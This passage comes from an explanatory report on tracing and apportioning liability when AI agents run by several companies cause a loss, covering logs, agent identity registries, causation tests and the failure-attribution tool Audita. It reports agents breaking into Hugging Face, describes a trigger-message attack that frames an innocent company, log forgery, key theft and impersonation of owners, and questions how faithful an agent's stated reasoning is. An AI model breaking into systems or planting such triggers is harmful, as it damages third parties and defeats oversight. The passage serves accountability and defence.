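Storage cost seems a weaker objection for text. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record. Even at that size, records of a million handoffs a day would take up about 12 terabytes after six months, which fits on one large hard drive. Video and sensor data would cost far more to store. Solozobov describes three levels of detail, from required fields only to a full record of the decision. Saving full records only for actions that look risky would be a mistake here, because every message in the cold-store case looked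 routine. Keeping basic records of all handoffs, and their full content for a limited period, would be safer.

The hardest objection to answer is that a good log can be used as evidence against the company that keeps it. A log can also clear a company, for example by proving that C's agent really did find no booking. But that will do little to reassure a company that expects its own agent to look bad, so voluntary logging is likely to be weakest where claimants need it most. This is one reason Srinivasan wants regulators to make handoff logs mandatory.

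### Obtaining a defendant's logs

The clinic is not entitled to see a log just because a company keeps one. The AI Act gives regulators access to logs but gives injured people no general right to them, so a claimant usually has to ask a court.

In American federal courts, each side can demand relevant records from the other once a case is under way, and can subpoena companies that are not defendants, such as a model developer. But the claimant first needs enough facts to file a plausible complaint. English courts can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim begins. Courts in much of continental Europe order far less disclosure, which is especially a problem when nearly all the evidence is on the defendants' computers.

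The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 narrows this gap for defective products, which under the directive include software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which is useful for logs because they can run to millions of lines.

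The directive would not help the clinic recover its $900,000. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured by a spoilt vaccine could use Article 9, but mainly against the manufacturer of a defective product, such as a system provider. A deployer is usually not the manufacturer. The European Commission proposed separate disclosure rules for negligence claims involving high-risk AI but withdrew them in 2025.

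Claimants also have to act quickly. The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, so a company could lawfully delete a log before the clinic had worked out whom to sue. In the United States, a letter demanding that the company preserve its logs helps, because the duty to preserve evidence begins once a company should reasonably expect a lawsuit.

### What a court may infer from missing logs

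Courts have long drawn conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

American federal courts are more cautious about drawing conclusions from missing electronic records than courts applying the EU directive. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party did not take reasonable steps to keep records it should have preserved, and the lost records cannot be replaced. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the court can order measures to repair that harm. It can presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them.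 The EU directive does not require intent. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

These rules mostly penalise companies for losing or withholding logs. A company that never created a log, and had no duty to, may be in a better position than one that kept logs and then deleted them. If B deleted its records, a court might infer that B's agent had departed from its specification. But the clinic would still have to show how much of the $900,000 resulted from that departure, and the inference would not count against A or C.

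## Tracing an agent to a company that can answer for it

In the cold-store case, the record of the lower stock figure was signed with company B's key. The signature helps the clinic only if the clinic can find out who holds the key and that company can pay. Srinivasan argues that without a verifiable identity standard, even perfect logs cannot connect a harmful action to the party responsible for the agent. Even if the clinic identified B and used a flawless log to win a $900,000 judgment, it could collect only $5,000 if B were a shell company with that amount in the bank.

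### What an identifier can establish

"Agent identity" can refer to four different facts, and an identifier that establishes one of them may not establish the others.

| Fact | In the cold store | Why a claimant needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software | Stock agent, version 3.2, and the model it runs on | Leads to the system provider and model developer, and to other customers with the same defect |
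| Which instance | The copy that handled this building's stock | Shows whose memory and logs to examine |
| Who deployed it | Company B | Names a defendant |
| What authority it had | May report free stock, may not place orders | Shows whether the agent exceeded its permissions |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as roughly one user plus one history of interaction, so two chats with the same model are two instances. Copies of the same software can behave differently, for example because an attacker has planted instructions in one of them, and a version number cannot tell them apart. An API key, the password a program uses to log in to a service, usually identifies a customer account, and only at that service.

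### The main proposals

Chan and colleagues propose an ID made up of an identifier, which names the system and the instance, and a set of attributes. The attributes could include a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and links to any agents that created the instance or were created by it. In one of their scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. They concede that the police could also trace internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

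An ID of this kind has to withstand three attacks. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to another agent, the deployer has to bind it cryptographically to each of the original agent's outputs. The recipient still has to trust whoever wrote the ID, and the writer may have made mistakes.

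*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. An agent could be bound to several parties, including an insurer that has agreed to take on some of the responsibility, and their names need not be public.

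Authority is the main concern of South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their design extends OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three signed files, called tokens:

- The user's ID token describes the person who is delegating. The OpenID provider, which runs the login service, issues it.
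- The agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its limitations.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, sets the limits of the task and has an expiry date.

A delegation token can still be out of date before it expires, for instance if the employee who signed it has lost the power to approve purchases. *Provable Authority* (2026) therefore describes a system that checks an agent against the organisation's record of authority for its human staff whenever someone relies on the agent's authority. The system also sets aside part of the agent's total spending limit before issuing a single-use credential, so two simultaneous orders cannot both use the last $10,000.

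Directories help agents find each other, and some also verify who is behind them. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes a directory modelled on the internet's domain name system (DNS), which converts website names into network addresses. When someone applies to register an agent, a registration authority validates the legal entity behind the application. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the agent's public key to its name and organisation. The name includes the agent's provider and version. If someone steals the key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate.

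However, the provider in that name may not be the deployer. If B bought its stock agent from the software firm that built it, the clinic might trace the name to that firm rather than to B, the deployer.

### One lookup from request to company

These designs could work together. Suppose A's purchasing agent asks B's system to bring an order forward, and B wants to know who is asking:

1. The request arrives with A's digital signature, the agent's registered name and a delegation token. The name gives the protocol, the agent, its capability, the provider (here company A) and the version.
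2. B's software sends the name to the directory. It gets back the agent's address and certificate, or an error if no such agent is registered.
3. The software checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate and has not revoked it.
4. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the request.
5. It checks the delegation token with the OpenID provider. The token should name an employee of A, refer to this agent, cover changes to orders and still be valid.
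6. B takes A's legal name from the certificate and looks it up in the official company register, which gives an address for serving a claim and, in some countries, recent accounts.

Neither technical design covers the last step, which is getting from an agent's name to a defendant. The accounts may also show whether A has any assets, or whether a richer parent company has put the agent in a subsidiary that has none.

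The clinic could not start this lookup itself because it never received a message from any of the agents. It would first have to get an agent's name from someone's log, or find out from the building's owner who runs the refrigeration. A directory searchable only by agent name is of little use to outsiders who don't know the name.

### What exists now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made identity part of a wider programme on agents. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, NIST promises to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

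NIST had already published a concept paper on identity that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It covers questions such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval. It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards such as OpenID Connect could address these questions. But the project would focus on agents inside an enterprise, and its first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which leaves out much of what a company needs when it deals with a stranger's agent. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement for a talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned.

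Two international bodies are hosting work at an earlier stage. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a community group on agent protocols. Srinivasan reports that the group is working on identity and discovery. It can publish specifications, but these would not be official W3C standards. The IETF has a draft for the directory described in *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025). The directory indexes agents by capability and uses signed records. As with the logging drafts, the existence of this draft is little evidence that companies will adopt it.

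The best public survey of agents is a research project rather than a registry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including who developed them and how they identify themselves. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Most of the agents do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index covers only publicly available, general-purpose products, so none of the cold-store agents would qualify.

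The US bill that comes closest to creating an agent registry is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Warner (2026) says it would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, so an agent that counts pallets for a warehouse would be excluded. The draft would also have required providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, CyberScoop reported.

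Two other American bills of 2026 concern identification. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced on 24 July, would require AI web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act followed in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Disclosure and monitoring could help an investigator, but they would not necessarily give an injured outsider a register to search.

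Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers will have to register most Annex III systems in an EU database. The database will mainly identify providers, and the cold-store agents would probably be exempt from registration for the reasons given in the previous section.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it identifies | Who runs it | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs from Chan and colleagues (2024) | Instances | Deployers | No, but governments or online services could demand an ID |
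| Delegation tokens from South and colleagues | A user, an agent and its permissions | An OpenID provider | No |
| Agent Name Service | Agents, by provider and version | A registry and certificate authority | No |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Providers of consumer agents | The FTC | Partly |
| AI Agent Index | Products | Academic researchers | No, the researchers choose the entries |

The entry for the June draft reads "partly" because of how the draft would enforce registration. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists registration as a duty of providers and says that a platform could block an unregistered agent. But CyberScoop reported that the FTC could only remove a provider from the list, not stop platforms from dealing with it. Pressure to register would therefore depend largely on the platforms.

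The companies most likely to leave a loss unpaid have the least reason to join a voluntary scheme. Such a scheme can still spread if enough businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Chan and colleagues point to website encryption, which became the norm without central enforcement because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it.

Private operators may also check too little. Chan and colleagues (2025) cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A public operator has less reason to please paying applicants, but the government would then have a list of who runs which agents.

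What to register matters more than who keeps the register. A register of models would be short but nearly useless here, because almost all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied use GPT, Claude or Gemini. A register of every instance would be precise but enormous, and out of date within minutes. For compensation, a register of deployers seems the best starting point. Each deployer would verify its legal identity once, then issue IDs to its own agents and keep a record of their IDs. American telephone companies already list themselves in a robocall database on a similar principle, as a later section explains.

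About 700 agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Davis Wright Tremaine describes. Telling the agents apart would help reconstruct what happened, but to bring a claim, Hugging Face mainly needs to know that they were all OpenAI's, which OpenAI itself reported.

A register of deployers would not guarantee payment unless it also required proof of insurance or a deposit. The Agent Name Service's registration form requires the agent's identifier, provider and certificate, but no information about insurance or assets. In Warner's June draft, independent bodies would vet providers for privacy, data security and loyalty to the user. Deposits are simple but hard to set at the right level. If B had deposited $100,000, the clinic could still be $800,000 short, while a required deposit of $900,000 would exclude many small companies.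 Compulsory insurance would tie up less of their money, if insurers were willing to sell it.

### Where tracing fails

Self-hosted open-source agents are the hardest to trace. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install. Each agent's owner configured it, and a separate company supplied the model. Some of the agents used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights an owner can download and run without involving any AI company. In that case, the owner may be the only deployer who could issue an ID.

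Chan and colleagues leave this case largely to future work, but suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt verifies only that an applicant controls a domain name, so a similar certificate for agents could give the clinic a domain name without identifying a company it could sue. Cloud providers could check the identities of customers who rent their computers, as banks check their customers' identities, but this would not cover agents that run on their owners' machines.

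Short-lived agents are easier to trace if the deployer is registered. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) gives every run of a temporary agent its own ID, even if the run lasts only seconds, and treats each copy as a new instance. A human reviewer couldn't approve registrations at that speed, but software could derive the IDs from the deployer's own ID. The deployer would have to keep the IDs on record after the agents stopped. Otherwise, the clinic might find a valid ID in a log that nobody could match to an agent.

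False and borrowed identities need different remedies. As with signed logs, a signature doesn't show who acted if someone has stolen B's key. It also doesn't show this if B has lent its ID to another company. Chan and colleagues think many owners wouldn't lend their IDs for fear of damaging their reputations, and that an ID should never be the only evidence in an investigation. A registry could also hold a company liable for anything signed with its key until it reports the key stolen. That would give companies a strong reason to guard their keys, but it would be harsh on a company whose key was stolen despite every reasonable precaution. Displayed names are much weaker evidence than signatures. Shapira and colleagues found that agents were vulnerable to people impersonating their owners, and warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority.

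The certificate may correctly name a foreign operator whose home courts will not enforce the clinic's judgment. A public registry could require foreign companies to keep a deposit or insurance in the country. A local representative would give the clinic somewhere to send its claim, but might not have to pay it.

Competing identification schemes also make agents harder to trace. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) compares systems built on domain names and finds that they store different information and require different numbers of lookups. One of them, DNS-AID, puts an agent's capabilities into its domain name and requires signed DNS records. The Agent Name Service spreads the information over several records and files, which the agent doing the lookup has to assemble. Microsoft has Entra Agent ID, and other projects use blockchains. If A, B and C each chose a different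 scheme, an investigator would need three lookups and might get a deployer from one, a software vendor from another and only an account number from the third. A shared minimum of information, such as the deployer's number in an official company register, would help more than forcing everyone into one directory.

### Privacy and the cost of entry

If an agent carries the same ID everywhere, others can also use that ID to track its user. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and incident reports could reveal who the user is even if the ID contains no name. Advertisers could then target the agent, attackers could pick out valuable victims, and governments could force deployers to identify users. Less anonymity could also deter whistleblowers.

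To protect privacy, a trusted intermediary could hold the deployer's name and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Alternatively, an agent could prove a single fact, such as that a real company is responsible for it, without revealing the rest. Both approaches reduce the risk, but they leave a database that someone could steal or misuse. The privacy objection is also much weaker for companies than for individuals, since companies already have to publish their names and addresses in official registers. A registry limited to business deployers would avoid most of the harm to privacy, though sole traders would need some protection.

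One objection to registration is that it could make market entry harder for small companies, since large ones can absorb the cost more easily. Chan and colleagues note that people who run their own agents could find themselves locked out of services or forced to use a commercial deployer. But Senator Mark Warner presents his *AI AGENT Act* (2026) as a way to avoid a market dominated by a few major players, and the June draft would make large platforms give registered agents access on fair terms. Whether registration helps or hurts small firms probably depends on how much it costs and what they get in return. Cheap automated checks would burden them far less than an annual audit.

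Chan and colleagues would limit any ID requirement to settings where agents can do serious damage, such as large financial transactions and contact with people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with lower limits. This sensibly reduces the burden, but the requirement would not cover the cold-store agents, because B's agent only reported a number and C's only switched off the cooling in bays that looked empty.

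## Working out which agents caused a loss

Even if the clinic has the logs and knows that A, B and C ran the agents, it still has to show which agents caused its loss. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act counts as a cause if the loss would not have happened without it.

### The but-for test

Taking the agents out of the cold store one at a time gives these results:

| Agent removed | Loss that remains | But-for amount |
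|---|---|---|
| A's | nothing | $900,000 |
| B's | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| C's | nothing | $900,000 |

All three agents are causes. The amounts attributed to them add up to $2.4 million, more than the $900,000 lost, because the test counts the same vaccines more than once. The loss of the first $300,000 worth depended on two agents, A's and C's, and the loss of the other $600,000 worth depended on all three. The test therefore identifies causes but does not divide the loss between them. A later section covers how to divide it.

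The amounts also depend on what we assume would have replaced the agent. With no agent, A would have moved no orders. If A had instead used an agent that brought orders forward only once, after the first dip, the loss would have been $300,000 and A's but-for amount would fall to $600,000. This matters in negligence, where the comparison is usually with what a careful company would have done.

### Where the but-for test fails

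Some changes to the facts make the test give the wrong answer or too many answers. Suppose company D also runs an energy-saving agent in the building.

When two agents' actions are each enough to cause a loss, neither company is responsible under the but-for test. For example, C's and D's agents send commands to cut the cooling at the same moment, and either command would have spoilt the vaccines. Without C's command, D's would still have spoilt them, and vice versa.

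D's command arrives ten minutes late, after C's has already cut the cooling. C's command spoilt the vaccines, but under the test it doesn't count as a cause, because D's command would have spoilt them anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause takes effect before another can.

A monitoring agent should have raised an alarm when the bays warmed up, but it didn't. This omission passes the but-for test, but so does the inaction of everyone else who could have checked the bays, including the clinic's own staff. The monitoring agent's omission differs only in that the agent had a duty to act. An investigator can also overlook the omission, because the log has no entry for a missing alarm.

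### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test in a 1985 article to deal with such cases. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, an act is a cause of a loss if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the loss and would not have been enough without that act.

When C and D send their commands at the same time, one set of conditions sufficient to spoil the vaccines is C's command, the vaccines being in the bay and nobody turning the cooling back on. C's command is necessary to that set because the other two conditions would not spoil the vaccines by themselves. The same reasoning applies to D's command, so both commands are causes.

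In the original cold-store case, A's and C's agents were enough to cause the first $300,000 of the loss, so B's agent is a cause of only the additional $600,000.

The test handles D's late command correctly only if it requires every condition in the set to have taken effect. D's command had no effect because the cooling was already off. Critics object that this requirement assumes an answer to the causal question the test is meant to settle. The objection seems less serious for a refrigeration system, since a record of when each switch opened would show which command cut the power.

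### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl give a more formal account, which represents an incident as variables and equations. Under Halpern's 2015 version, X is an actual cause of a loss if:

1. X and the loss both happened.
2. Changing X would have prevented the loss, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

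The second condition handles the late command. Let C and D equal 1 if each company's agent sent its command, and let E_C and E_D equal 1 if the command actually cut the cooling:

- E_C = C
- E_D = 1 only if D = 1 and E_C = 0
- Loss = 1 if E_C = 1 or E_D = 1

Both agents sent a command, but only C's took effect, so E_C = 1 and E_D = 0. If we remove C's command (C = 0) while holding E_D at 0, neither command cuts the cooling and the vaccines don't spoil, so C's command was a cause. Removing D's command instead leaves E_C at 1 and the vaccines still spoil, so D's command was not a cause.

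When two commands are simultaneous, the loss still happens if only one is removed. The smallest change that would prevent it is removing both, so the pair of commands is the cause and each command is part of it.

Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the loss depends on the act. A but-for cause has k = 0 and scores 1. C's simultaneous command has k = 1, because the loss depends on it only if D's command is removed. C and D therefore each score one half.

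The halves add up to 1 only by coincidence. In the original case, A's, B's and C's agents each score 1 for the full $900,000 loss, so the scores are not shares of it. A score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the company's own conduct. If ten agents had each sent a sufficient command, each would score one tenth, even though C's agent would have acted exactly as before.

### Finding the cause from a transcript

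Most automated methods have a language model read the record of a failed job and identify the agent at fault. The best-known benchmark for them, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts labelled the earliest step that would have led to success if corrected, and the agent that took it. In the original tests, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

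Both figures have since risen considerably. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes EMFA, which traces an error back through the steps that used it and looks for agents stuck in unproductive loops. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used what it received at a handoff. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked newer models to attribute failures without a special method.

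| Method | Right agent, 58 longer runs | Right step, 58 longer runs | Right agent, 126 shorter runs | Right step, 126 shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| CHIEF, an earlier method | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| BLADE | 59% | 31% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

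The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Claude percentages appear to be based on only about half of the runs in each group, and EMFA's come from GPT-4o, a much older model. But even the best-scoring methods miss the decisive step in nearly half of the shorter runs and about three fifths of the longer ones.

BLADE's approach is the most relevant to disputes between companies, because it separates an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. In one example, a program correctly found that, of the US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. In the cold store, such a check could catch C's agent treating "no booking" as "empty bay". It would be less likely to catch the loop, where A's and B's agents used each other's messages in line with their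 specifications.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would put responsibility on the receiving agent, since it is free to reject what it receives. That is a reasonable argument for making companies check incoming data. But the rule does not single out one company when agents send data to each other in a loop, because every agent in the loop is a receiving agent. It would also excuse a company that sent false information to a recipient with no practical way to check it.

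A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failed runs. Each repeats the start of a successful run exactly until one injected error, so the step where the failure began is known. BLADE finds the right step in 57% to 81% of runs from three of the agent systems included. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that high scores on parts of this benchmark can come from superficial clues. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error. A court should therefore ask how an attribution tool performs on failures that weren't deliberately introduced.

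The benchmarks also assume that each failure has one culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures can often be reasonably attributed in several ways, and that earlier tests underrated models by accepting only one answer. In Du and Chen's experiments with teams of agents solving maths problems, 138 of 145 failures had joint causes, with one agent making a mistake and another failing in its duty to catch it.

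A transcript shows what happened before a failure, but not what would have happened if an earlier event had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an event in an agent's history should restore the agent to that point, change only that event and run it again. Letting a model run tests can also help it judge failures. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that executes code while investigating failures on a software benchmark. Its best version came close to human reviewers' level of agreement, although access to code did not help every model equally.

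### How Audita works

Audita, the system that Du and Chen propose, combines the tamper-evident logs described earlier with the causal tests above. It works in six steps:

1. **Record.** Besides its signature and its references to earlier messages, each message states its intended effect, such as "cooling off in bay 12". Audita classifies messages as certified, suspect or missing.
2. **Outcome.** An operator defines the harm as a condition that the software can check, for example that a bay holding vaccines became too warm. Audita then collects every certified message that led to it.
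3. **Production gate.** Audita drops any message whose intended effect did not happen or did not contribute to the harm. D's late command would go at this point.
4. **Grading.** The remaining messages receive degrees of responsibility. Actions that a company had a duty to take but did not, such as raising an alarm, are candidates too.
5. **Replay.** Audita reruns the incident with the suspected cause changed. If the risk of harm does not fall by a set margin, Audita does not report that cause.
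6. **Findings.** For each company, Audita reports separately whether it had a duty, whether it breached that duty and whether the breach mattered, along with the harm that followed.

Unlike naming a single culprit, separate findings can show that a company broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or that it caused the harm while following every rule. Audita also labels an agent a "conduit" if it only passed on a message accurately. When records are missing, it gives a range for each degree of responsibility instead of a single number.

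The findings depend heavily on the duties registered beforehand. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If A, B and C had registered only their agents' specifications, and the record captured every relevant influence, Audita would find that all three agents caused the $900,000 loss and that none was culpable. Du and Chen intend such findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, which would still decide who is legally liable.

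### Audita's results

Du and Chen first tested Audita on the maths teams, each with a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and a verifier. They generated three sets of 480 cases with deliberately injected faults, then measured each method's error, meaning how far its scores were from the correct degrees of responsibility.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the whole transcript | 0.589 |
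| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average an agent's effect over many combinations of agents | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct maths answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The version without the answers did slightly better because it did not blame an agent that followed its duties but made an honest mistake. However, Audita had a larger error than Shapley values with the smallest of three models (0.111 versus 0.041).

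The second test used CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents based on patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. It covers redundant commands, overtaken commands and omissions. Audita made no errors, while the language-model judges' average error ranged from 0.303 to 0.343. In 300 accidents that nobody had caused, Audita blamed no one, while the language models always named someone, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

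These comparisons favour Audita, because the correct answers use the same kind of duties and degrees of responsibility that Audita calculates. A perfect score on CulpaBench shows that the software applies its definitions correctly, but not that those definitions match what a court would decide. The experiments also took place in software, with no real robots or commercial systems.

The results on tampering may be more useful in practice. Forged messages had no effect on Audita's findings, whereas the same forgeries in an unsigned log framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts. Du and Chen also tested a subtler attack by an insider with a valid key. The insider's agent behaves well unless it receives a certain message from the victim, in which case it issues a harmful command that refers to that message. This makes the victim's message a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 such incidents,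 the victim always had the maximum degree of causal responsibility, but Audita identified the attacker every time and never found the victim culpable, because the victim had not breached a duty. An attacker can therefore give another company a high causal score, so the score alone doesn't prove blame.

Audita has limits even when its log is complete. Its running time doubles with each additional candidate cause, and it can handle about eight within a second. It also applies only to harm that occurs at an identifiable moment, so it can't analyze gradual losses, such as those caused by pricing agents that keep prices high for months.

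### When an incident cannot be rerun

Audita assumes that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody has stolen a signing key. Earlier sections dealt with stolen keys. The first two assumptions are particularly doubtful when different companies run the agents.

Exact replay requires the same model weights, software, settings and random numbers. Processing several requests at once can change how a computer rounds numbers, which can change the output, so Du and Chen run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot control these details, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the investigation.

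Replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of a test environment from each of 24 saved points and ran them with the same fixed script, without an AI model. Tools in the environment failed at random. The five copies from each point agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored it, every replay matched the original.

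Experts for A and B could make the same mistake, replaying the cold-store incident and getting identical results that are both wrong. To guard against this, an investigator should first replay the incident without changing anything and check that every step matches the log. Checking only the final result isn't enough, because in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test the final score never changed, even when the steps did.

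If exact replay is impossible, investigators can rerun the incident many times and compare how often the loss occurs. Suppose the full loss occurs in 85 of 100 runs with B's agent and in 10 of 100 with a plain stock count in its place. That would be good evidence that B's agent greatly increased the risk, but would leave some doubt about what happened on this occasion. Audita reports such results with a confidence interval and a measure of how closely the replays followed the log. Du and Chen could not rerun 184 static records from Who&When, and on those a simplified version of Audita identified the right agent only 41% of the time, no better than ordinary language-model judges.

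Replaying the cold-store case would also require cooperation from three companies and a simulation of how quickly each bay warms up. IMDA's working group noted that cost, time and trade secrecy can make it impractical to establish the full facts. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that handles this kind of uncertainty sensibly. Where possible, the system varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately, and it labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" if it cannot isolate the cause.

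Influence outside the log is harder to correct for, because an investigator may not know that it exists. Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the recorded channel. Audita then missed about 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not shift any of that blame to innocent parties. In the cold store, a log of the agents' messages would omit the booking database that C's agent read, so Audita could miss A's and B's roles and find only that C's agent had cut the cooling. An investigator relying on an incomplete log could therefore clear a company that contributed to the loss.

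### An agent's stated reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may preserve it. B's agent might have written, "A's orders are speeding up, so demand is rising." It may be a mistake to treat this like an employee's explanation, even though it reads like one.

IMDA advises caution because a model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation is not a direct record of how the model reached its decision and may leave out steps. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. IMDA cites a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought is Not Explainability*, but also an analysis from the evaluation group METR arguing that such reasoning may still be highly informative.

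There is some evidence that seeing an agent's reasoning helps investigators. Xu and Gao asked three language models to find errors in records of an agent playing text-based games. The models found 56% to 59% of the errors when the records included the agent's reasoning, but only 11% to 15% when they didn't. However, the benchmark's creators had produced each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, so the reasoning may have revealed these errors more clearly than it would reveal natural ones.

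A model's answers also do not always reflect the information in its internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models while those models searched transcripts for errors. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The models were judging other agents' failures, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model's account of its own decision is complete.

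Explanations that an agent gives after the incident deserve less weight than reasoning recorded at the time. The agent has no direct record of its earlier internal processing, and it may be a poor critic of itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own thinking.

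An investigator could test an agent's stated reason by replaying the event with that reason removed. For example, they could give B's agent the same stock count with orders arriving at the normal rate. If it still reported 340 pallets instead of 400, the faster orders were probably not why it held stock back. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would use what investigators can observe about an AI system, namely the goals it pursues, what it predicts and which safeguards it has, as evidence of the choices made by the people and companies behind it. A court ultimately has to judge those choices.

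An agent's stated reasoning can be useful evidence even when it did not cause the action. If C's agent had written "this bay may contain goods without a booking" before cutting the cooling, the log would show that the danger was recognisable from the information available, whether or not that thought affected the agent's decision.

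## Whether anyone is at fault when every agent worked as designed

All three cold-store agents helped cause the clinic's loss, and all three met their specifications. Neither fact is enough to decide whether a company is liable in negligence. People at each company chose or accepted its agent's specification, connected the agent to other companies' systems and decided what it could do without approval. The clinic has to show that at least one of those decisions was careless.

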